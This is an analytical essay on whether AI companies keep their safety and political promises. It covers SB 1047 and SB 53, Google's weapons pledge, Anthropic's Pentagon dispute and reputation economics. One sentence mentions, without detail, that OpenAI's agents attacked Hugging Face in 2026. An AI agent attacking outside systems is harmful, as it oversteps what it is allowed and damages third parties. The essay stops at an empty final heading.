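Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. After Anthropic rewrote its policy, he said that, as far as he could recall, whenever an AI company promises to do an expensive safe thing later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". He allowed one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. In Yudkowsky's view, Hassabis stuck to his plan, but Google then broke its promise about the board.

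The claim fits the 20% pledge well. It fits Anthropic's promise to pause less closely, because Anthropic withdrew that promise before any pause was due. Yudkowsky could reply that this is worse for his opponents, since the company gave up the promise when it only expected to have to make a sacrifice.

His phrase "every single time" is still too strong. In 2023 Anthropic promised to have its ASL-3 protections in place before it released a model that needed them. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The protections took years of work, and filters of this kind use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. So Anthropic kept most of a promise that was burdensome to keep. It didn't keep all of it, because about a week before the release it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.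 OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 may be a second exception.

Neither of these required nearly as much sacrifice as a long pause would. A more careful version of Yudkowsky's claim would be that AI companies have kept some promises that required moderate sacrifice, but that no company has yet kept one that threatened its position in the race. I can't find a counterexample to that among the cases here. But very few promises of that size have come due, and a short run of failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If companies kept one in three of their most demanding promises, they would still break three in a row about 30% of the time (two-thirds cubed), and an observer who had seen only those three would conclude that companies never keep such promises.

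### Why a list of broken promises can't give a rate

Several groups collect examples of AI companies going back on their word. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares what companies and their leaders have said with what they did next. One entry contrasts the idea that Anthropic would not work to advance the state of the art with its announcement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed competitors' models. Such lists are useful to anyone about to rely on a similar assurance, but we can't use them to work out how often companies break their promises.

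Some of the entries aren't about promises. The list contrasts Altman's remark that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later, milder statements about its effects. He may have been inconsistent or changed his mind, but he hadn't promised to keep his earlier view. The same remark appears in more than one entry, so the number of entries doesn't match the number of separate complaints.

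The larger problem is that a list like this leaves out the promises a company has kept and those that haven't been tested. Two hypothetical companies have each made 40 safety promises and broken four. At the first, ten promises have been tested, meaning they came due when keeping them required a sacrifice, and the company kept six. At the second, only four have been tested, and the company broke them all. Their lists of broken promises are equally long, but the first company broke 40% of its tested promises and the second broke 100%. We can learn hardly anything yet from the remaining promises, 30 at the first company and 36 at the second.

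Kept promises are also harder to see than broken ones. A journalist might write about a safety report that is three weeks late, but would seldom write about one that came out on time. Keeping a promise not to do something may leave no public trace. Counting every kept promise wouldn't solve the problem, because a company could improve its score by promising dozens of things it was going to do anyway.

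The Seoul commitments come closest to giving a real failure rate, because we know every company that made the promise and when it was due. Six of the original 16 companies, or 38%, had no proper framework by about the deadline. That is a high rate for a promise that was fairly easy to keep, though it reflects companies like Mistral and Zhipu more than those with the most advanced models, all of which published frameworks. No similar count exists for promises that are harder to keep.

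Companies could make it possible to calculate how often they keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for instance six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part and whether they would have done it anyway. The researchers single out Anthropic for a web page that matched each of its commitments with the actions it had taken. Anthropic still publishes such an account, last updated in July 2026, and archives earlier editions, so outsiders can see what has changed. But the account describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its commitments, and calculating a rate requires knowing which ones it has met.

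## What are a company's political commitments, and have companies kept them?

Political commitments are even harder to assess than safety commitments, because much of what companies say about politics isn't a promise. Dario Amodei is giving an opinion when he tells senators what the law should require. His company is making a conditional promise when it tells a legislator that it will back her bill if she makes certain changes. A company that says it won't build weapons is making a promise about its own conduct. Critics often list all three as broken promises, but an opinion isn't a promise, and a conditional promise binds the company only if the condition is met.

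| What the company gives | What it owes | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion on policy | Honesty about its present view, and an explanation if it changes its mind | Nothing, but the company deceives people if it privately argues the opposite |
| A pledge to support, or not oppose, a kind of law | Support, or at least silence, when such a bill comes up | Lobbying against such a bill, or paying others to fight it |
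| A pledge about what it will do for governments | Refusal, even when the customer insists | Supplying the use it ruled out |

Pledges to support legislation are the easiest to evade, because a company can find fault with any bill. A company that has pledged to support mandatory testing can fairly object to a badly drafted clause in a testing bill. But if it objects to five testing bills, each time over a different clause, its pledge meant very little. A reasonable check is whether the company says what bill it would accept and then backs that bill when someone proposes it.

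### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic did say which bill it would accept. SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to adopt a safety and security protocol, much like the safety frameworks that several companies had already published. The state could have sued a company whose protocol fell short, even if nobody had been hurt.

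In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the committee handling the bill that it didn't support the text as it stood. It wanted the state to make companies publish protocols and tell the truth about them, but not to decide what the protocols should contain. After a catastrophe, a court could consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for advanced AI, remove a rule requiring cloud providers to verify their large customers' identities, narrow whistleblower protections, and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

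Anthropic ended the letter with an unusually clear pledge, saying it was "committed to supporting the bill if all of our proposed amendments are made". If legislators accepted only some of them, the company "may or may not" support the bill.

*California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that lawmakers accepted some of the changes Anthropic had proposed to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, called the amendments "very reasonable". The new version gave the state less power over AI companies. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

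Anthropic didn't break its pledge, because the condition was never met. According to the August letter, legislators hadn't addressed its requests on cloud customers, incident reports and whistleblowers. Even by Samin's count, they had fully met only five requests, partly met three and refused one. Anthropic had also warned Wiener, with the words "may or may not", that partial concessions might win him nothing.

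Samin has a better complaint about the August letter's subject line. People who write to Californian officials in support of a bill normally say so there. Anthropic's July letter was headed "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", but the August letter gave only the bill's number and author. Samin argues that the governor's staff wouldn't have filed it as a letter of support, and that Anthropic could therefore tell its safety-minded employees it had backed the bill and its investors that it hadn't. He is right about the headings, but he doesn't show that Anthropic told these groups different things.

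Samin also charged that Anthropic had lobbied hard to weaken the bill, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than its competitors only because its staff pushed back. The Anthropic employee who replied to his post called the first charge complicated and the other two false. In the employee's view, the company had proposed replacing a strong bill that couldn't succeed with a weaker one that could. A sceptical reader asked how Anthropic's leaders could have been so sure that the original would fail, when strong support from a major AI company would have improved its chances. Newsom's veto of even the weaker bill doesn't settle this, because he might have found it harder to reject a bill that a leading developer openly supported.

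Anthropic did weaken the bill, but the changes it proposed would have left more of it in place than some critics suggest. ControlAI says that Anthropic lobbied to allow fines only after a catastrophe, and Samin wrote that the company opposed any enforcement before harm occurs and any duty to write a protocol. But in its July letter, Anthropic asked the state to require protocols. Its proposal would also have let the state act before harm occurred if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

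Amodei's opinion seems to have changed more than his company acknowledged. In 2023 he told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits during training. A year later Anthropic argued that the science was too young for California to prescribe them. In its July letter, Anthropic cited his testimony on how dangerous AI might become, but not the remedy he had recommended. He may have trusted federal officials, but not a state, to design good tests. Or Anthropic may have learned from first applying its Responsible Scaling Policy to a product, which it said "uncovered many ambiguities." Either would be a respectable reason. Amodei hadn't promised the senators anything, so it would have been enough for Anthropic to acknowledge the change in a sentence.

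### A bill closer to what Anthropic wanted

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which relies mainly on companies disclosing their safety practices. Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous year's bill. The company repeated that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but said AI would keep advancing even if Washington hadn't agreed on any. Newsom signed the bill that September.

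The endorsement fits Anthropic's 2024 request for a law about publication and honesty. It is also some evidence that the company's objections to SB 1047 were real, since a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would probably have found new objections. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would support a law that required something expensive, because the company was already publishing much of what a disclosure law would require.

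Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also gave people a reason to expect that the company wouldn't try to undo the law. If it lobbied Congress to override SB 53 without replacing it, Wiener could fairly feel betrayed. He would have less reason to complain if Anthropic supported a federal law at least as strong, because the company had said all along that it would prefer one.

### OpenAI from licensing to national rules

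OpenAI's record on regulation consists mostly of opinions. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license work on the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. A month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 model as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

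ControlAI contrasts this European lobbying with OpenAI's public support for regulation. But OpenAI lobbied the Europeans in 2022, before Altman spoke to the Senate, so the lobbying can't have broken any commitment he made there. The two positions are also compatible, since someone can want licences for very powerful future models and light rules for present ones. The senators could still have judged his proposal better if he had told them about the lobbying.

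In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. According to ThePrint, it said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create legal uncertainty. This was consistent with wanting a federal licence. But in May 2025, at a Senate hearing on how the United States could win the AI race, Altman said that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies released their models. Requiring a licence that an agency can refuse is very close to requiring such approval, so he had largely reversed his position.

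Altman had never promised to support licensing, so he was free to change his mind, but he did owe people an explanation. The theme of the 2025 hearing was competition with China. That was already a familiar worry in 2023, so it doesn't by itself explain why licensing looked wise then and disastrous two years later.

Political donations by a company or its leaders can affect whether people believe its public positions. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million and supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The fund later campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced models. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't commit OpenAI to a position. But a legislator who sees OpenAI's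 president paying for attacks on a colleague may well give less weight to the company's public statements about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of its own money to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. That donation at least matches what the company says in public.

On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This call is an opinion, but it comes close to a pledge of support, because legislators may spend months drafting a bill because of it. OpenAI would go back on it by lobbying, or paying a group to lobby, against a bill that did what it had asked for. If Brockman's fund attacked the bill's sponsors while OpenAI praised the bill, that alone wouldn't show that the company had broken its word, but OpenAI should then say publicly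 that Brockman, its president, was acting against its position.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's best-known political commitment was a list of AI uses that it would not pursue. In 2018 several thousand of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles containing the list, which included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

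In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. The new principles instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

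Google can reasonably call this a revision, because the 2018 text warned that the list might change as the company gained experience. But most readers would have taken that to mean Google might adjust the list, not delete it. Employees who had accepted the list as settling the Maven dispute had an especially strong claim to a proper explanation. In its blog post, Google gave its reasoning but didn't plainly tell them that it had dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. Google also already knew about the competition it cited when it made the pledge, because China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

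Google would have clearly broken its pledge only if it had supplied technology for a forbidden use while the list was still in force. Critics point to Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google has said the contract isn't aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. Outsiders can't see what a customer does with rented computers, and a cloud provider may not see all of it either. A company that sells general-purpose tools can therefore break a pledge about their use without outsiders, or perhaps even its own leaders, noticing.

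### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic give up its limits on how Claude could be used. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a later court filing in which Anthropic says the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then insisted that September on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

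In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

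Amodei refused a day before the deadline. He did not object to military work in general, and noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the demand. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the department's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses the company wanted to rule out.

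In March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Pentagon staff had up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors could no longer use them in their work for the department. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon the previous July, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company estimates that the exclusion has since cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has confirmed that estimate, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul notes in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

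Anthropic could have given up both limits without breaking its contract, because a restriction on how a customer uses a product is the customer's promise to the supplier, and the supplier can normally waive it. But Amodei publicly refused to give them up, which invited Americans who feared surveillance, and employees who didn't want to build autonomous weapons, to count on the company. By the test used in earlier sections, that is close enough to a promise, and Anthropic kept it even though doing so hurt the company considerably.

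Anthropic's promise is narrower than some of its admirers may think, because the company had already given up all but two of its restrictions on the department. NDTV Profit reports that Amodei objects to autonomous weapons because today's AI systems aren't reliable enough, so he could agree to supply AI for such weapons one day without contradicting himself. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military also used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. This would break Anthropic's pledge only if the operations involved one of the two forbidden uses, and the report doesn't say that they did.

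The department describes the dispute differently. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the limits were much wider than Anthropic says. He may have meant older terms, but he was explaining why the company was still a risk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't plan properly if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

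The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Hegseth had issued a second designation under a different law, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the model after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

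The appeals court majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law wasn't meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

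Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By then Anthropic still had its two limits, and the department still excluded it.

Anthropic's refusal gave people who feared surveillance reason to trust it more after February, and it made the department trust it less. This fits Annette Baier's point that we trust someone with something in particular. A supplier can't be fully reliable both to a customer who wants every lawful use and to a public it has assured that some of those uses are off limits.

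In the previous section, no company risked its position in the AI race to keep a safety promise. Anthropic came closer to doing so with this commitment. Common Dreams reported in February that xAI had already signed an agreement with the Pentagon and that Google was near one, so competitors were ready to take Anthropic's place. Amodei couldn't have known how much business he would lose. Anthropic turned out to be able to afford the loss, raising $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

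### What companies promise together

In July 2026 AI companies endorsed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A company that endorses a letter about how its industry should behave is normally giving an opinion, unless the letter says what each signatory will do. A company that has said only that everyone should slow down together may look hypocritical if it trains its next model at full speed, but it hasn't broken its word. It would come much closer to breaking it if it lobbied against a joint slowdown, or refused to join one that its main competitors had accepted.

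The companies are still far from a joint promise. Amodei's September essay also called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress and for international cooperation, but Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for more definite action. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

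Trump's phrase fairly describes a promise. Most promises between people have no legal force either, and we still blame people who break them. A signatory would break the Accord by never appointing an auditor, or, in substance, by appointing one and withholding the information needed for an audit.

It is less clear who could release the companies from their promise. The president could if they made it only to him, but his permission wouldn't be enough if they also made it to the public. He might give it readily, since he had said earlier that month that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The Accord was then five days old, so the companies had barely had time to keep or break it.

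### When companies say one thing in private

The most serious accusations about political commitments concern private meetings. TIME reported in 2024 that AI companies whose executives called for regulation at public hearings often argued in private for permissive or voluntary rules, according to people who were present or knew what had been said. Samin made similar claims about Anthropic, writing that its representatives had privately opposed mandatory safety frameworks in Europe and that Jack Clark, one of its founders, had urged a congressman in December 2024 to support a federal law overriding state rules on AI.

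If these accounts are accurate, the companies may have deceived people without breaking a promise. A company that publicly says "we favour mandatory testing" is stating its opinion. If it privately argues against all mandatory testing that same week, its public statement was false when it made it, so it can't excuse itself by saying that opinions change. If it had also pledged to support a testing law, it would be breaking that pledge. Legislators could complain in both cases, but only in the second could they say that the company owed them its support.

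A private argument can also seem to contradict a company's public position more than it does. A lobbyist might say, "We support testing, but this clause would make us test the wrong things." Listeners may later disagree about whether the lobbyist was trying to improve the bill or kill it. A commenter made a similar point about Clark's alleged conversation. The congressman may already have been planning to override state laws, and much depends on which state rules a federal law would remove and what would replace them. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but a person can oppose such a ban and still favour a strong federal law that replaces state laws.

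Official records rarely show whether a company has kept its political commitments. In the United States, federal lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed and roughly how much it spent, but not necessarily what it asked for. Companies can also leave unpopular arguments to a trade association. Most accounts of private meetings come from people who want the bill to pass or fail, and the few neutral people in the room usually have to work with the company again, which gives them a reason not to criticize it.

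Outsiders can check a company's arguments more easily when the company publishes them. Anyone can compare Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 with what its critics say about them. Clark warned publicly that fines under New York's RAISE Act posed "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, and its sponsor quickly said that Clark was misleading people. Clark may have been careless rather than dishonest, but anyone could read the bill and see that he was wrong. If he had said the same thing privately to a legislator who hadn't read the bill, probably nobody would have corrected him.

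## When does a company have reason to keep a promise that has become costly?

A company can make a promise sincerely, learn nothing new, and still prefer to break it when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how this happens. Its explanation differs from the two that people usually give for a dropped promise, that the company was lying or that circumstances changed.

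### Best to make, but not best to keep

Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure it would never pay for dams there, they would build somewhere else. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people know this in advance. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, the public would gain most if every firm could copy it, but people who expected that would have less reason to invent anything.

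Economists call this time inconsistency. It arises even though the officials look ahead and, at every stage, choose what is best from then on. People decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do tomorrow. Officials who make a plan at the start can take account of how it will affect those decisions, but officials who decide afresh tomorrow will ignore that effect because the houses will already be there.

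A pledge to pause training has the same structure. The company benefits early, when engineers join because of the pledge and legislators hold back because they expect the company to restrain itself. By the time a pause is due, the company already has those benefits and faces only the cost, though its leaders may care about safety as much as they did before. Outsiders who foresee this will discount the pledge from the start, which hurts a company that intends to keep it.

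Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a rule that officials couldn't reconsider later, such as a law against building on a flood plain. No such law binds a company to a voluntary promise, but the company may still keep it to protect its reputation.

### What is a reputation worth?

Suppose an AI company gains *b* each year from being believed, because customers hand over their data and good engineers accept its job offers. Breaking a promise would bring a one-time gain, *g*, but from next year nobody would believe the company again. If each year counts for a fraction *d* of the year before, the company would lose *bd* next year, *bd²* the year after, and so on forever. These losses add up to *bd*/(1 − *d*), so the company does at least as well by keeping the promise if *g* is no larger than that.

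If *b* is $1 billion and *d* is 0.9, the limit is $9 billion, so the company keeps its promise even when breaking it would gain $5 billion. But if the company also sees a 40% chance each year that somebody wins the AI race and reputation stops mattering, there is only a 60% chance that its reputation will still matter a year later. That lowers *d* to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and the limit to about $1.2 billion, so the company would break its promise for the same $5 billion.

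| Yearly chance that the race ends | Value of *d* | Largest temptation the company resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | $9.0 billion |
| 10% | 0.81 | $4.3 billion |
| 20% | 0.72 | $2.6 billion |
| 40% | 0.54 | $1.2 billion |

The $5 billion breach is profitable if the chance that reputation will stop mattering is above about 7% a year. This is a particular problem for AI companies because leaders who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have the least to fear from a ruined reputation later, and they are also likely to make the most serious safety promises. They may be wrong, since a company that won the race might still need the cooperation of governments, but the calculation depends on what they believe when they decide.

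### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that everyone notices a breach. If outsiders have only a 50% chance of finding out, the expected loss in the $9 billion case falls to $4.5 billion, which is less than the $5 billion the company would gain by breaking its promise. Disagreement about what the company promised also reduces the loss, so a company loses less by breaking a vague promise than a precise one. If half the people who matter accept that it never promised to pause, it loses only half its reputation by carrying on.

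The formula also assumes that a disgraced company never recovers. *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2026) lists companies that tried to repair their reputations. Siemens recovered from a corruption scandal and Mattel from selling toys with lead paint, while the blood-testing company Theranos closed. If our AI company could win back everyone's belief after three years, a breach would cost it only about $2.4 billion ($0.9 billion, $0.81 billion and $0.73 billion). The paper also reports a laboratory experiment in which students played firms and customers. Firms that could reform after a scandal were more likely to cheat in the first place. In the paper's model, this effect is weaker when a hired manager runs the firm, because the manager loses the job when the cheating comes out and doesn't share in the recovery.

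The risk of losing staff can give a company more reason to keep a promise. If breaking it would drive out 100 researchers who cost $10 million each to replace, the company would lose another $1 billion. That could decide a close case, but it wouldn't be enough if the company would gain $5 billion by breaking the promise and its other losses would come to only $1.2 billion.

Conscience is the largest omission from the view that companies keep promises only to protect their reputations. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, Shleifer and Summers (1988) thought it implausible that reputation is the only reason to trust a manager, or anyone else. Most people tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and Shleifer and Summers cite evidence that travellers tip no less than regular customers. In the late 1970s, when inflation was reducing the value of pensions, most American firms with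 the standard kind of pension plan raised their payments although no contract required it. Some managers may have done this to impress current employees, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

### A name that outlasts its owners

Leaders leave, so a company's reputation has to belong to something that outlasts them. In *Corporate culture and economic theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps suggested that it can belong to the company's name. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) give a numerical version of his argument.

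A buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If the buyer doesn't, neither gains anything. If the buyer does and the seller is honest, each gains 1, but if the seller cheats, he gains 2 and the buyer loses 1. A seller who is in business for only one day would cheat, so nobody would trust him. Suppose he can buy a respected name in the morning and sell it to the next seller that evening at the same price, but only if he hasn't cheated. An honest seller gets his money back and ends the day with 1, while a cheat ends it with 2 minus the price of the name. If the name costs more than 1, the seller does better by being honest, so customers could trust that name for a century even though each seller lasts only a day.

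Shares can have the same effect in a real company. A chief executive who plans to leave next year has little use for the company's reputation in 2035, but if he owns shares, he can profit from that reputation now by selling them. This restrains him only if investors value a reputation for keeping safety promises and would discover a breach before he sold. Investors who think a pledge to pause is a waste of money might pay more for his shares if the company broke it.

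Kreps also saw that nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that an unforeseen event makes it hard to say whether an employer has treated its workers fairly, and unless people agree on that, reputation can't serve as a reward or punishment. Kreps thought corporate culture could supply the agreement, through principles that managers and staff both know and can apply to new situations. Anthropic seems to have lacked such an agreement about its promise to pause, since many of its staff described the promise as far more binding than Holden Karnofsky thought.

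### Owners who gain by breaking it

A company's new owner may not want to keep its promises. Shleifer and Summers pointed out that a business depends on many unwritten understandings. For example, a firm may pay young workers less than they are worth and let them expect to earn more than they are worth when they are older. Once the workers are older, shareholders would gain by dismissing them. But workers won't accept this deal if they expect managers to break it, so shareholders profit by appointing managers who will keep their word even when it costs the firm money, and by making those managers hard to remove.

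After a hostile takeover, the new owner dismisses the managers, breaks the understandings, and passes much of the gain to the old shareholders in the price it pays for their shares. The sums can be large because payroll is usually much bigger than profit. In Shleifer and Summers's example, a firm with a payroll of $70 a year makes a profit of $10 and is worth $100. If its managers overpay the staff by 5%, profit falls by $3.50 and the firm's value by 35%. An AI company with the same proportions, spending $70 billion a year on staff and computing, could raise its annual profit by $3.5 billion by dropping safety work that took up 5% of that spending.

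Shleifer and Summers made a stronger case that takeovers can work this way than that they usually do. They admitted that dismissals and rising share prices would also follow if a new owner were simply cutting waste. An AI company could come to break its promises in the same way without a takeover, if new investors made their money conditional on a change of policy or chief executive. Those investors may never have heard of the old promises, or may have paid less for their shares because of them.

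When a company breaks a promise, some of the damage falls on other companies. Shleifer and Summers reported that people who lost their jobs after takeovers often said they would never trust a large corporation again. If engineers read that one AI company has dropped its safety pledge, they may also stop believing its competitors. The company that dropped its pledge has no reason to consider that harm to them.

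### Does losing trust ruin an auditor?

The commenter on Samin's post who said that auditors can't risk losing their reputation said the same of many safety-critical industries. The commenter thought AI could become similar, with a few companies earning so much trust that using a less trusted competitor would look irresponsible.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, seems to be a good example. It audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, Andersen officials told staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, which required them to destroy documents, although the firm knew that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, was about to investigate. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm, and it collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously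 overturned the conviction in 2005 (Totenberg, *Supreme Court Throws Out Arthur Andersen Conviction*, 2005), too late to save the business.

The timing suggests that lost trust alone wasn't enough to make clients leave Andersen. Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that about 95% of the Andersen clients in one sample didn't change auditor until prosecutors had charged the firm. Some may have left because they thought less of Andersen, and others because they doubted a firm facing a criminal trial could keep auditing them. Reputation did matter to some clients, since those with more press coverage and more large investors left sooner. Investors also marked down companies because Andersen had audited them, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002), which put the cost at $37.1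 million.

KPMG, another of the five, survived its own scandal. In August 2005 it admitted criminal wrongdoing in a tax scheme. The Justice Department said the scheme had produced more than $11 billion in false tax losses for wealthy clients and at least $115 million in fees for the firm. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million, and prosecutors deferred the criminal case (IRS, *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations*, 2005). They dropped the charge in January 2007 because KPMG had met their conditions (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*).

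After the tax fraud, KPMG also gave companies reason to distrust its audits. In 2019 the SEC charged it with altering past audit work after receiving stolen information about which audits inspectors would check. Many of its auditors had also cheated in training exams. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes a $50 million settlement that required KPMG to hire a consultant to review its ethics. So an audit firm can break trust twice and stay in business. The clearest difference between KPMG and Andersen is that prosecutors gave KPMG a deal after taking Andersen to trial.

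Companies in safety-critical industries have also faced uneven consequences for their failures. Takata went bankrupt in 2017 after manipulating test data on its airbags. Boeing has had repeated quality problems and replaced its chief executive, but airlines can't easily find another supplier of large aircraft. Customers who want the most capable AI models also have few companies to choose from.

Concern for its reputation gives an AI company reason to keep a promise only if customers care about that promise, find out when the company breaks it, and can switch to a competitor. A promise to keep medical records confidential could meet all three conditions, but a promise to pause training mainly protects people who aren't customers. Customers may even prefer the company that breaks it. An AI industry that depends on its customers' trust might therefore protect their data very well and still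 do little about catastrophic risks.

Kreps's game also shows why trust is hard to establish. If buyers expect sellers to cheat, a good reputation is worth nothing and sellers have no reason to protect it. Either high or low trust can persist because everyone expects it to. No AI company can change these expectations alone, but a few large buyers, such as governments or hospital groups, might if they agreed to buy only from companies with a good record of keeping their commitments.

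### Promising alone or promising together

Competition makes some promises much more expensive to keep than others. Suppose pausing alone would cost a company $5 billion, because its customers would move to a competitor, but pausing would cost only $1 billion if its competitors paused too. If the company will give up at most $1.2 billion to protect its reputation, it will keep a promise to pause if its competitors do, but break a promise to pause whatever they do. Outsiders who can work this out should trust the conditional promise more, although it sounds weaker. Anthropic relied partly on this kind of reasoning when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

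A condition attached to a promise can also excuse almost anything the company does. Suppose a company promises to pause unless some competitor is being careless. If each of five competitors has an independent 20% chance of being careless in a given year, at least one will be careless, and the company will be excused from pausing, in about 67% of years. With ten competitors the figure is 89%. The company also usually judges for itself whether its competitors are careless, often with little information about them and a strong interest in finding that they are.

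If two companies each promise to pause once the other does, both can keep racing forever without breaking their promises. One has to pause first, or they have to agree on a date and a way to check that both have stopped. An unconditional promise from one company can get this started, which is the best argument for making one even when the company might not keep it. But the company should then tell people how likely it is to break the promise, because engineers and legislators will otherwise plan as if it were certain to be kept.

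A well-written escape clause would name the competitors that count, specify what evidence of carelessness is needed, and let somebody outside the company decide whether that evidence exists. It would also leave other duties in place, since a competitor's recklessness may be a reason not to pause but isn't a reason to skip safety tests or hide the results. Companies can make those other commitments unconditional, because keeping them costs far less than pausing.

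### Reliable or trustworthy?

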